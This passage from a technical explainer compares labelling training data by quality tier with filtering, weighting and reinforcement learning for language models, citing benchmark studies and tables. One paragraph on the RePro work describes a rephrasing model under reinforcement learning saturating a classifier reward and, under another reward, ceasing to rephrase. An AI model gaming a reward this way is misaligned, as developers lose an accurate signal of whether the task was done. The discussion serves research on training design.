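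Labelled training also did better than ordinary training in larger models already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens, though part of the benefit was that it harmed existing performance less. The 18-trillion-token model solved 92.1% of GSM8K before any training on Crane Math, 78.3% after ordinary training on it and 87.5% after labelled training. The same model scored 10.3 points higher on HumanEval with labelled training than with ordinary training, but 4.7 points lower on MBPP.

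### Why the top label did badly on code

Only about 3.5% of Swallow Code got the top mark, and Cui and colleagues describe these programs as templated and stylistically narrow. The rubric is a likely cause, because its five criteria suit general text and none covers whether a program runs or how fast it is. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric may score code highly for being conventional rather than good. One critique that represents the lowest mark includes the objection "It is a code snippet, not a written pre-training document".

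Fujii and colleagues found that selecting code with a rubric designed for it helped little more than filtering with a standard style checker. A language model scored programs on ten style criteria, such as naming and readability, and they kept those that scored at least 6 out of 10. This raised the HumanEval score by less than one point over the style checker. Rewriting the programs raised it by about 14 points.

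A small top tier is also a poor training set by itself. Cui and colleagues trained models on only the top tier of Crane Math, on the top two tiers and on the top three. The performance of the model trained on the top tier alone eventually declined, probably because it was overfitting to the few examples it kept seeing. The models trained on more tiers kept improving. All of these models were trained with labels, so the comparison shows the value of the extra data, not of labelling.

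The program errors show more directly what went wrong under the "high" label. The table gives the most common outcomes as percentages of all programs.

| Outcome | HumanEval, "medium-low" | HumanEval, "high" | MBPP, "medium-low" | MBPP, "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 44.8 | 36.0 | 60.5 | 50.3 |
| Ran but gave a wrong answer | 45.2 | 45.5 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| Used an undefined name | 3.1 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
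| Failed to import a library | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 11.7 |

The extra failures under "high" came from programs that referred to something missing. The label did not make wrong answers noticeably more common on either test. On MBPP, the missing item was mostly a library, and failed imports rose with each label from "medium-low" to "high". On HumanEval, it was a name the program had never defined, such as a helper function, and failed imports were rare.

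Some of the failed imports may be due to the test environment, unlike undefined names, which fail on any machine. Cui and colleagues think that higher labels push the model towards external libraries that were not installed on the test machine, and such a program might run on a user's computer.

Fujii and colleagues saw both problems without using any labels. Models trained on code from their first round of rewriting tried to import libraries that didn't exist and called undefined functions. The team added a second round partly to fix this, by making each program self-contained. The programs labelled "high" may have been the ones that still had these problems.

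Part of the difference in errors could also come from different amounts of training. Cui and colleagues measured each label at the point in training where it scored best, so two columns of the table can come from versions of the model where one had more training than the other.

### How labels broke a programming test

A different training run provided the clearest case of a label changing something other than quality. Cui and colleagues trained the same starting model on Dolmino, a broad mixture of web text, mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, and tested it on the original version of MBPP. The model solved 49.6% of the tasks without a label, but 21.8% with "high". Every other label also cut the score by roughly half or more, with "medium-high" giving the lowest score, 12.5%.

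One MBPP task asks for a function that finds the volume of a triangular prism. The prompt includes a sample test in which `find_Volume`, called with 10, 8 and 6, should return 240. With the label set to "high", the model named its function `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. The test failed because `find_Volume` did not exist, whether or not the calculation was right.

Cui and colleagues checked the names in all the generated programs. Without a label, 3.9% had the wrong name, compared with 58.3% under "high". Under "high", programs with the wrong name passed only 2.4% of the time, while those with the right name passed 53.9% of the time. Correctly named programs written without a label passed slightly less often, at 50.3%, but this comparison is not quite fair because the tasks on which the model kept the given name may have been easier.

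They concluded that the low score was an artefact of the test, and changed the prompt to end with the first line of the function, including its name and inputs. The model then only had to write the body. The scores became:

| Label | Original MBPP | MBPP with the first line supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| "low" | 25.3 | 61.5 |
| "medium-low" | 13.3 | 61.5 |
| "medium" | 13.3 | 61.3 |
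| "medium-high" | 12.5 | 59.9 |
| "high" | 21.8 | 59.4 |

All of their other MBPP results, including those in the earlier tables, use the changed version.

The change gives a better measure of whether the model can solve the problem, but the original failure was real, because the sample test showed the required name and the labelled prompts led the model to ignore it. A programmer who needs a function to fit into existing software would have the same problem.

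The renaming probably came from the rewritten training code. When Fujii and colleagues trained a model on code rewritten for style, the same kind of renaming lowered its MBPP score by about 10 points, and they dropped the benchmark. Their model had no labels and adopted the new naming style in general, whereas the model of Cui and colleagues used it mainly when a label was set.

### A scale of quality or a switch between styles

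With the first line supplied, every label raised the score by at least 7.3 points over no label, but "high" scored 2.1 points lower than "low". If the labels acted as a scale of quality, "low" would have produced worse programs than no label.

The choice of documents to label may explain this result. In this run, Cui and colleagues labelled only Crane Math and Crane Code, about 22% of the training tokens. *Olmo 3* reports that Crane Code was made with the same two-stage rewriting process as Swallow Code. Every label, even "low", therefore also marked a document as one of these tidy rewrites, while unlabelled text could be anything from a web page to a scientific paper. A model that reads "low" before a programming task can predict that rewritten code will follow, and even the worst of that code may suit the test better than the average program elsewhere in the mixture.

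The same thing may have happened with Swallow Code alone. Every document in that collection had a label, but the model had already been trained on 95 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Here too, the model scored higher on MBPP with the "low" label than with no label.

Cui and colleagues also trained a model with labels on the whole Dolmino mixture, so a label no longer distinguished the rewrites from the rest of the data. The table compares the two ways of labelling.

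| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Labels on the rewrites only | Labels on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.7 | 41.2 | 68.5 |
| MATH | 39.6 | 51.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| MBPP | 52.5 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 46.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |

When all the data was labelled, the gain on MATH fell from 12.0 points to 0.2, and the gain on HumanEval fell from 13.3 to 2.3. This drop would be expected if most of the gains had come from the labels marking the source of the data. Cui and colleagues instead attribute it to the judge's scores being less reliable for ordinary web text, which dilutes the signal, though both explanations could be true.

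The GSM8K score, by contrast, rose to 68.5. Cui and colleagues point out that the mixture contains GSM8K's own training problems, which had labels only in the second version. *Olmo 3* adds that the mixture includes more than 10 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics whose developers used GSM8K to measure how well it worked. Here too, a label may have helped by steering the model toward text that resembles the test.

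However, marking the source can't explain all of the labels' effect. When only the rewrites had labels, the GSM8K score rose at every step, from 21.2 with "low" through 32.4, 39.9 and 41.2 to 43.9 with "high". All five labels marked the same sources, so the differences between them must come from the tiers. The labels seem to have affected mathematics scores by marking both source and quality, whereas almost all of their effect on MBPP came from marking the source.

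Other work also gives reason to doubt that an automatic ranking measures quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compared two ways of ordering pretraining text. In the first, the researchers took a web corpus as the highest level and constructed versions of it at controlled lower levels of quality. Training on higher levels gave larger improvements, as expected. In the second, they sorted text by a quality classifier's scores, and the improvements did not follow that order.

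A developer could separate the two effects by shuffling the tiers among the rewrites and leaving all other documents unlabelled. Any gain that remained would come from marking the source. A developer could also label source and quality separately, as *Nucleus-Image* (2026) does for an image generator. Its training prompts indicate whether an image is a photograph, an illustration or synthetic, and also how good it is, so that the model doesn't confuse source with quality.

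Switching a model into a particular style can still be useful in ways that pass rates may not measure. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a reward for code quality to reinforcement learning. The model's programs were correct about as often as before, but people preferred them in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Cui and colleagues did not ask people to read the programs written under each label, so the "high" programs could be easier to read or maintain even though fewer of them passed.

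### Choosing the label on the test itself

Cui and colleagues report gains for Crane Math and Swallow Code using the best label for each benchmark. The gains were 8.2 points on GSM8K with "medium", 10.1 on MATH with "medium-high", and 9.2 on HumanEval and 11.0 on MBPP with "medium-low", an average of 9.6. Using "high" for every benchmark would have given gains of 5.5, 9.6, 0.4 and 0.7 points, in the same order, an average of about 4.

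Some of the difference between 9.6 and 4 is real, but choosing a label by its test score also favours labels that scored well by chance. Cui and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary model the same choice between five labels and none. This gives both models the same number of attempts and also serves as the plain-instruction comparison.

The matched search doesn't remove all of the luck. The ordinary model never learned what the labels mean, so its answers probably change little from one label to the next, and the best of six similar scores is only slightly above their average. The labelled model's answers change a great deal, so chance can raise its best score by more. Choosing the best point in training separately for each label adds more opportunities for a score to be high by chance.

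The label that the search finds also may not be the best one for a model trained on different data. On HumanEval, the best label was "medium-low" after training on Swallow Code but "medium-high" after training on the Dolmino mixture. With Dolmino, "medium-high" scored 50.5 and "medium-low" scored 46.5.

The choice of label mattered less across a broad set of tasks. In the Dolmino run with labels on the rewrites only, Cui and colleagues used "medium-high" for all eight benchmarks, which gave an average of 53.1. "High" would have given 51.7, still 4.9 points above ordinary training. "Low" gave 46.6, about the same as no label.

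### Critiques in place of labels

Cui and colleagues also trained models with a written critique before each document instead of a one-word label. The judge wrote these critiques when it marked the documents, summing up each text's strengths and weaknesses in a sentence or two. On the Dolmino mixture, models trained with critiques averaged 55.7, compared with 53.1 for those trained with tier labels.

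At inference, the model needs a critique of an answer that doesn't exist yet. Cui and colleagues therefore had Claude, Anthropic's language model, study the training critiques and write typical examples for each mark, along with short versions such as "High quality content." Claude wrote 27 critiques for mathematics and 23 for code. They tried all 50 on the benchmarks, whereas the labels had given them only five options.

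The same search helped the ordinary model, which was trained without critiques. Its average rose from 46.8 to 49.6, and its MATH score rose from 39.6 to 48.7, above the 46.5 of the model trained with critiques. Some of the benefit of critiques therefore comes from the wording of the prompt or from the larger search. When each is compared with an ordinary model given the same options, critiques gain 6.1 points and labels gain 6.3, so critiques no longer have an advantage over labels.

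GSM8K also accounts for most of the 2.6-point difference between the two formats. Critiques scored 59.5 there, while labels scored 41.2. On the other seven benchmarks, critiques were ahead by an average of only 0.4 points. They were 4.4 points ahead on HumanEval and 5.1 points behind on MATH.

In the runs on a single collection, critiques usually did worse than the best label. They scored 46.8 on GSM8K and 46.1 on MATH, compared with 52.1 and 49.0 for the best label. On HumanEval they were slightly ahead, at 45.9 against 44.8. On MBPP they scored 47.5, below both the best label's 60.6 and ordinary training. Cui and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to the general-purpose rubric, because critiques that follow it assess how well a program teaches but barely address how well it works.

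## Labelling compared with filtering, weighting and reinforcement learning

A developer who has scored a dataset can use the scores for filtering, weighting or reinforcement learning instead of labelling. In controlled comparisons, labels have often done well, but filtering has sometimes matched or beaten them, and the best method has varied by model.

### What each method aims at

Suppose a developer filters a dataset to keep only the top tier. With unlimited data, an ideal model trained on those examples would learn $p(y \mid x, \text{top})$, the distribution of top-tier answers to a prompt $x$. An ideal model trained on the full dataset with tier labels would produce the same distribution when the user sets the label to the top tier. Labels can do better only because real data are limited, and training on the lower tiers may also improve the model's top-tier answers. Labels also let the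 user choose another tier.

Weighting and reinforcement learning have a common target too. If each example's loss has the weight $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how steeply the weights rise, the ideal model is

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the same optimum if it starts from a model that matches the data. In the example about stale bread, one-liners made up 60% of the answers, short explanations 30% and explanations with advice 10%. If these score 0, 1 and 2, a $\beta$ of 1 changes the shares to 28%, 38% and 34%. Halving $\beta$ changes them to 7%, 27% and 66%, whereas setting the top label gave the best kind only 31%.

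Steep weights reduce the effective size of a dataset, because a few examples then dominate training. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the effective size is a fraction $e^{-1/\beta^2}$ of the number of examples, which is 37% when $\beta$ is 1 and less than 2% when it is 0.5. Keeping the top fifth of 100,000 examples raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations and leaves 20,000 examples. Weights that raise the average by the same amount give an effective size of 14,000. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit by generating new answers.

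| Use of the score | Low-scoring examples | Cost in training | Cost at inference | Push towards the scorer's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deleted | One round of scoring, then shorter passes through the data | None | Depends on the cut point |
| Weighting | Kept, with little influence | One round of scoring | None | Grows as the weights get steeper |
| Labelling | Kept at full weight under a lower label | One round of scoring | A few tokens, or double with guidance | Depends on the top cut point, and acts when someone sets the label |
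| Reinforcement learning | The model's own weak answers become less likely | Repeated generation and scoring | None | Can keep growing as training continues |

Scoring a fixed dataset takes fairly little computation. Cui and colleagues count six operations per model parameter for each training token, and two for each token that a judge reads or writes. Scoring adds 11% to the computation if the scorer is as large as the model and training makes three passes through the data. Sampling eight answers to a prompt and scoring them all takes more than five times as much computation as one training pass over one of them. In the toxicity test by Li and colleagues, training took 7.6 hours with filtering, 8.1 with labels and 12.9 with PPO.

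Reinforcement learning also tests a scorer much harder than the other methods do, because the model keeps searching for answers that score well. *RePro* (2025) describes training a language model to rephrase web text for pretraining. One candidate reward was a simple text classifier that had worked best for selecting web pages. Its score quickly rose to a high value and stayed there, so it no longer distinguished better rewrites from worse ones. A second candidate estimated how much each document helped training. Its reward stayed low and finally fell to zero, when the model had stopped rephrasing. A scorer good enough for filtering or labelling may therefore still be a bad reward.

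### The first controlled comparison

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering and weighting, using the same scores for each method. They trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code.

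Labelling put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each sentence or line, and the model was prompted with "good" at inference. This worked substantially better than one label per document. Filtering dropped documents with low average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens as with the other methods. There were two kinds of weighting, one by score and one by how far the score exceeded the model's own prediction of it. A fifth method, unlikelihood training, lowered the probability of tokens in bad sentences.

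Labels cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, and it beat labels on code style. But on personal information and code style, it moved the model's text furthest from GPT-3's, a difference the researchers treated as a sign of lost ability. Both kinds of weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly, and the models still lost a good deal of ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little on the other tasks.

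Labelled models also kept their general language skills. They were slightly more accurate than ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage, while most of the other methods lowered accuracy. On the HumanEval programming problems, however, every method did worse than ordinary training, except that filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Labelling did no better than filtering or weighting on these problems, and sometimes did worse.

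The same tools scored the training text and the results, so the reductions partly measure how well each model learned the scoring tool's criteria. The labels marked faults that a program can detect in a single sentence, which is easier than telling a good explanation from an excellent one.

Another test introduced labels late in training, as instruction tuning does. When the model trained normally for the first half of its tokens and with labels for the second half, its score for leaking personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 for labels throughout. The gap widened when only the last tenth of training had labels. Instruction tuning usually makes up far less than a tenth of training, so results from labelled pretraining probably overstate what labels can do during instruction tuning.

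### Later comparisons

Korbak and colleagues mention an early follow-up, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), whose developers got good results against toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text. Cui and colleagues later applied labelling to models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters and to instruction tuning, where the gains were one or two points.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models by filtering single tokens from the pretraining data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, it set back learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would. A developer who wants a model to lack an ability has to filter the data rather than label it, because a labelled model still learns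 whatever the low tier contains and can reproduce it when someone asks.

The most complete recent comparison comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, using 5,000 simulated demonstrations in which people had sometimes hesitated or taken detours. They scored each demonstration by how steadily it progressed, then used the scores to weight the demonstrations, to keep only the best half, or to add one of five equal-sized tiers to the instruction, as in "Quality: 5". They then fine-tuned every model on 24 new tasks and ran 1,200 trials.

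The table shows the success rates for one version of the score and one label per demonstration.

| Model | Ordinary training | Labels | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 0.6 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 3.8 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 2.1 |

If the trials were independent, the standard errors of these gains would be about 2.0, 1.0 and 1.8 points, so only SmolVLA's gain is clearly larger than chance alone would explain. Across two ways of scoring and two levels of detail, the ranking of methods varied by model. Labels did best for SmolVLA. For π0.5, labels and weights did about equally well, and both beat filtering. For X-VLA, filtering beat labels in all four settings.

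Labels usually worked better when applied to whole demonstrations, while filtering usually worked better on short stretches of movement. By contrast, Korbak and colleagues got more from labels on single sentences. One possible reason is that a sentence can be toxic by itself, whereas a pause in a robot's movement may be sensible preparation for the next step. Instruction tuning usually labels whole responses, which is more like labelling a whole demonstration.

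Yan and colleagues also compared filtering with keeping a random half of the data, a check that many filtering studies leave out. Selecting by their main score beat random selection by 1.1 to 5.8 points for SmolVLA and X-VLA. Although their other score agreed better with human judgements of the demonstrations, using it to select short stretches for X-VLA was 3 points worse than random selection.

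### What instruction-tuning recipes do with reward scores

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open model family, describes using reward scores to filter training data. Most of the answers came from models, so they needed careful cleaning. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gave it the highest rating, on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code.

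Meta kept an example if either method approved it. This rule retains good answers that one scorer undervalues, but also every weak answer that either scorer overrates. Meta then grouped the conversations by content and ranked the examples within each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, so each example was compared with others on similar subjects. Ranking tiers within a task addresses the same problem.

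Djuhera and colleagues built TuluTalk, an open dataset from 2025, by applying their median cutoff to the whole of Tulu and SmolTalk. It contains 808,000 of the roughly two million examples. They relaxed the cutoff for under-represented tasks, where a score above the lowest quarter was enough and a merely good prompt could also pass if its answer scored in the top quarter.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.6 on fourteen benchmarks after training on TuluTalk, compared with 51.4 for the full SmolTalk dataset and 50.3 for the full Tulu dataset. TuluTalk's main benefit is therefore its smaller size. The comparison doesn't show that the reward scores were responsible for the result, because Djuhera and colleagues did not train on a random mixture of the same size, and combining two complementary datasets could help by itself.

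OpenThoughts found no answer filter that beat keeping all the answers. Cui and colleagues keep everything and add labels.

### Whether higher-scored data trains a better model

Filtering and labelling both assume that data with higher scores are better to learn from. Necula and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 for four simple measures of instruction data. None of them is a reward-model score:

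- **Length** is the number of tokens in the whole example.
- **Response ratio** is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt.
- **Semantic density** measures how rare the words in the response are.
- **Alignment** is how similar the prompt and response are in meaning, according to a small language model.

They sorted each dataset by each measure, cut it into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this made 48 training runs. Each run used a tenth of the dataset's training examples, about 275,000 before binning. They measured each model's perplexity (lower is better) on the correct answers to held-out prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to 100 prompts.

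Response ratio was the only measure whose high bin consistently gave the lowest perplexity. The length bins showed no regular pattern. High alignment and high semantic density looked useful on Natural Instructions but not on FLAN, where the middle alignment bin did better than the high one. Claude's grades overlapped heavily between bins, although the high response-ratio bin tended to be near the top. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

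Overlap between the measures explains the odd result for alignment. On Natural Instructions, 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the high alignment bin. On FLAN, 49% were in the middle bin and 20% in the high one. When Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with high alignment hardly changed the results for response ratio.

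The model learns mostly from answer tokens, and response ratio succeeded because its high bin had far more of them, which has little to do with quality. The bins had equal numbers of tokens in total, but a typical FLAN example in the high bin had 44 prompt tokens and about 25 answer tokens, while a typical example in the other bins had 114 prompt tokens and 3 answer tokens. Many examples in the other bins had one-word answers such as "positive".

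This result also shows a difference between filtering and labelling. A developer with a fixed token budget might sensibly select examples with high response ratios. But a label for high response ratio would only instruct the model to write a long answer to a short prompt, which few users want as a general rule. A score can help select training data without measuring answer quality, but it is worth turning into a label only if higher scores mean better answers.

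### The case for keeping low-scoring examples

Low-scoring examples cover subjects, formats and kinds of request that the best examples may lack. Cui and colleagues trained a model on only the top tier of Crane Math, and it began to get worse after about $10^{21}$ operations, which is at most 22 billion training tokens for a model of that size. The gap between it and the models trained on more tiers grew with further training.

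This supports keeping more data when training repeats it many times, though it doesn't test labelling. Instruction tuning can also repeat data, and Cui and colleagues made two to seven passes through their instruction sets.

A strict filter harms rare tasks most. Even with the relaxed cutoffs used for TuluTalk, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer HumanEval problems after training on it (56.5%) than after training on all of Tulu (58.5%).

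A model can also learn from the contrast between weak and good answers. If the training data contain both for the same question, the model can use the labels to learn which differences matter. Li and colleagues have the best evidence that labels help with such data, because their labelled models beat a model trained on the same repeated examples without labels. Their full method also beat filters that kept anywhere from the top 10% to the top 60%, on both code and toxicity, so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't explain why filtering did worse. The contrast between good and bad answers is much weaker when each prompt has only one response.

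### The case against keeping them

A model trained on labelled data spends part of its training learning to write low-tier answers that nobody will request. Small models have the least capacity to spare, which might explain why training with labels did poorly on HumanEval in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues.

In more direct evidence from Li and colleagues, keeping the thresholds below the median raised average worst-case toxicity from 0.115 to 0.156, which is worse than filtering. But keeping these thresholds also makes the top label rarer, so the weak examples may not be the cause of the increase. For both toxicity and code, a cutoff at the median generally worked well, while a much higher one left too little data.

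The other danger is leakage, where a labelled model prompted without a label imitates the whole mixture of answers in its training data, including the bad ones that a filter would have removed. A model trained on few unlabelled prompts may also handle them poorly. That could explain why the model that Cui and colleagues trained on fully labelled mathematics data did worse than the ordinary model on MATH when no label was set, though not on GSM8K.

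A model trained with labels on only 22% of its tokens averaged 46.8 on eight benchmarks when used without a label, the same as the ordinary model. Frequent training on unlabelled text seems to prevent a drop in performance when the label is missing, but it can't remove the weak answers from the training mixture.

A developer could fix that by leaving the label out of some top-tier examples and no others. The model would then learn to give top-tier answers both with the top label and with no label, though it would have fewer examples from which to learn the label. A developer could also add a short final stage in which every example is good and has the top label. Yan and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned their robot models on new tasks, again with some labels left out. For models pretrained with labels, this gave better average results than fine-tuning without labels, whether or not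 they used the label at inference.

### A decision guide

The table gives the conditions that favour each approach. The sizes are rough, because few experiments have varied them.

| | Filter, or train on everything without labels | Label | Sample new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | A few thousand examples spread over many tasks | Tens of thousands or more, with hundreds of top-tier examples in each task | Many prompts but few good answers |
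| Spread of scores | Nearly all high, or high with a few clear failures | Good answers are a small and clearly different part | Even the top tier is not good enough |
| Responses per prompt | One | Several, of different quality | One, but the model can write more |
| Trust in the scorer | It can recognize failures | It can rank answers to similar prompts | It still works when a model searches for its errors |
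| Budget for sampling | None | None, or enough for one round | Enough for repeated rounds |

Dataset size matters less when the model has only one task. Li and colleagues improved product recommendations with labels on 4,096 examples, but a general chat model has to learn what the label means for each kind of request.

A developer who is unsure should first train one model on the top tier and another on a random selection of the same size. If the top-tier model does no better on an independent test, setting the top-tier label at inference is unlikely to help, because filtering and labelling aim at the same distribution of answers. If it does better, the developer should then train a labelled model on the full dataset and test whether it beats both the filtered model and one trained on the full dataset without labels.

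When the scorer is only good at finding failures, filtering out only the lowest-scoring answers limits the damage from its biases. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the bottom tenth raises the average score by only 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for keeping the top fifth. The developer can also combine filtering with labelling by deleting answers that are wrong or harmful and labelling the rest. This keeps most of the coverage, and no one can ask for the deleted answers by setting a low label.

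If each prompt has only one response, it is worth using some spare compute to generate more. The best of eight responses scores, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for its prompt if the scores follow a bell curve. The developer can train on the best response alone or label all eight, and either way each response is ranked only against others to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources mainly when software can check the responses, as in much of mathematics and programming, because the model then has fewer scoring errors to exploit.
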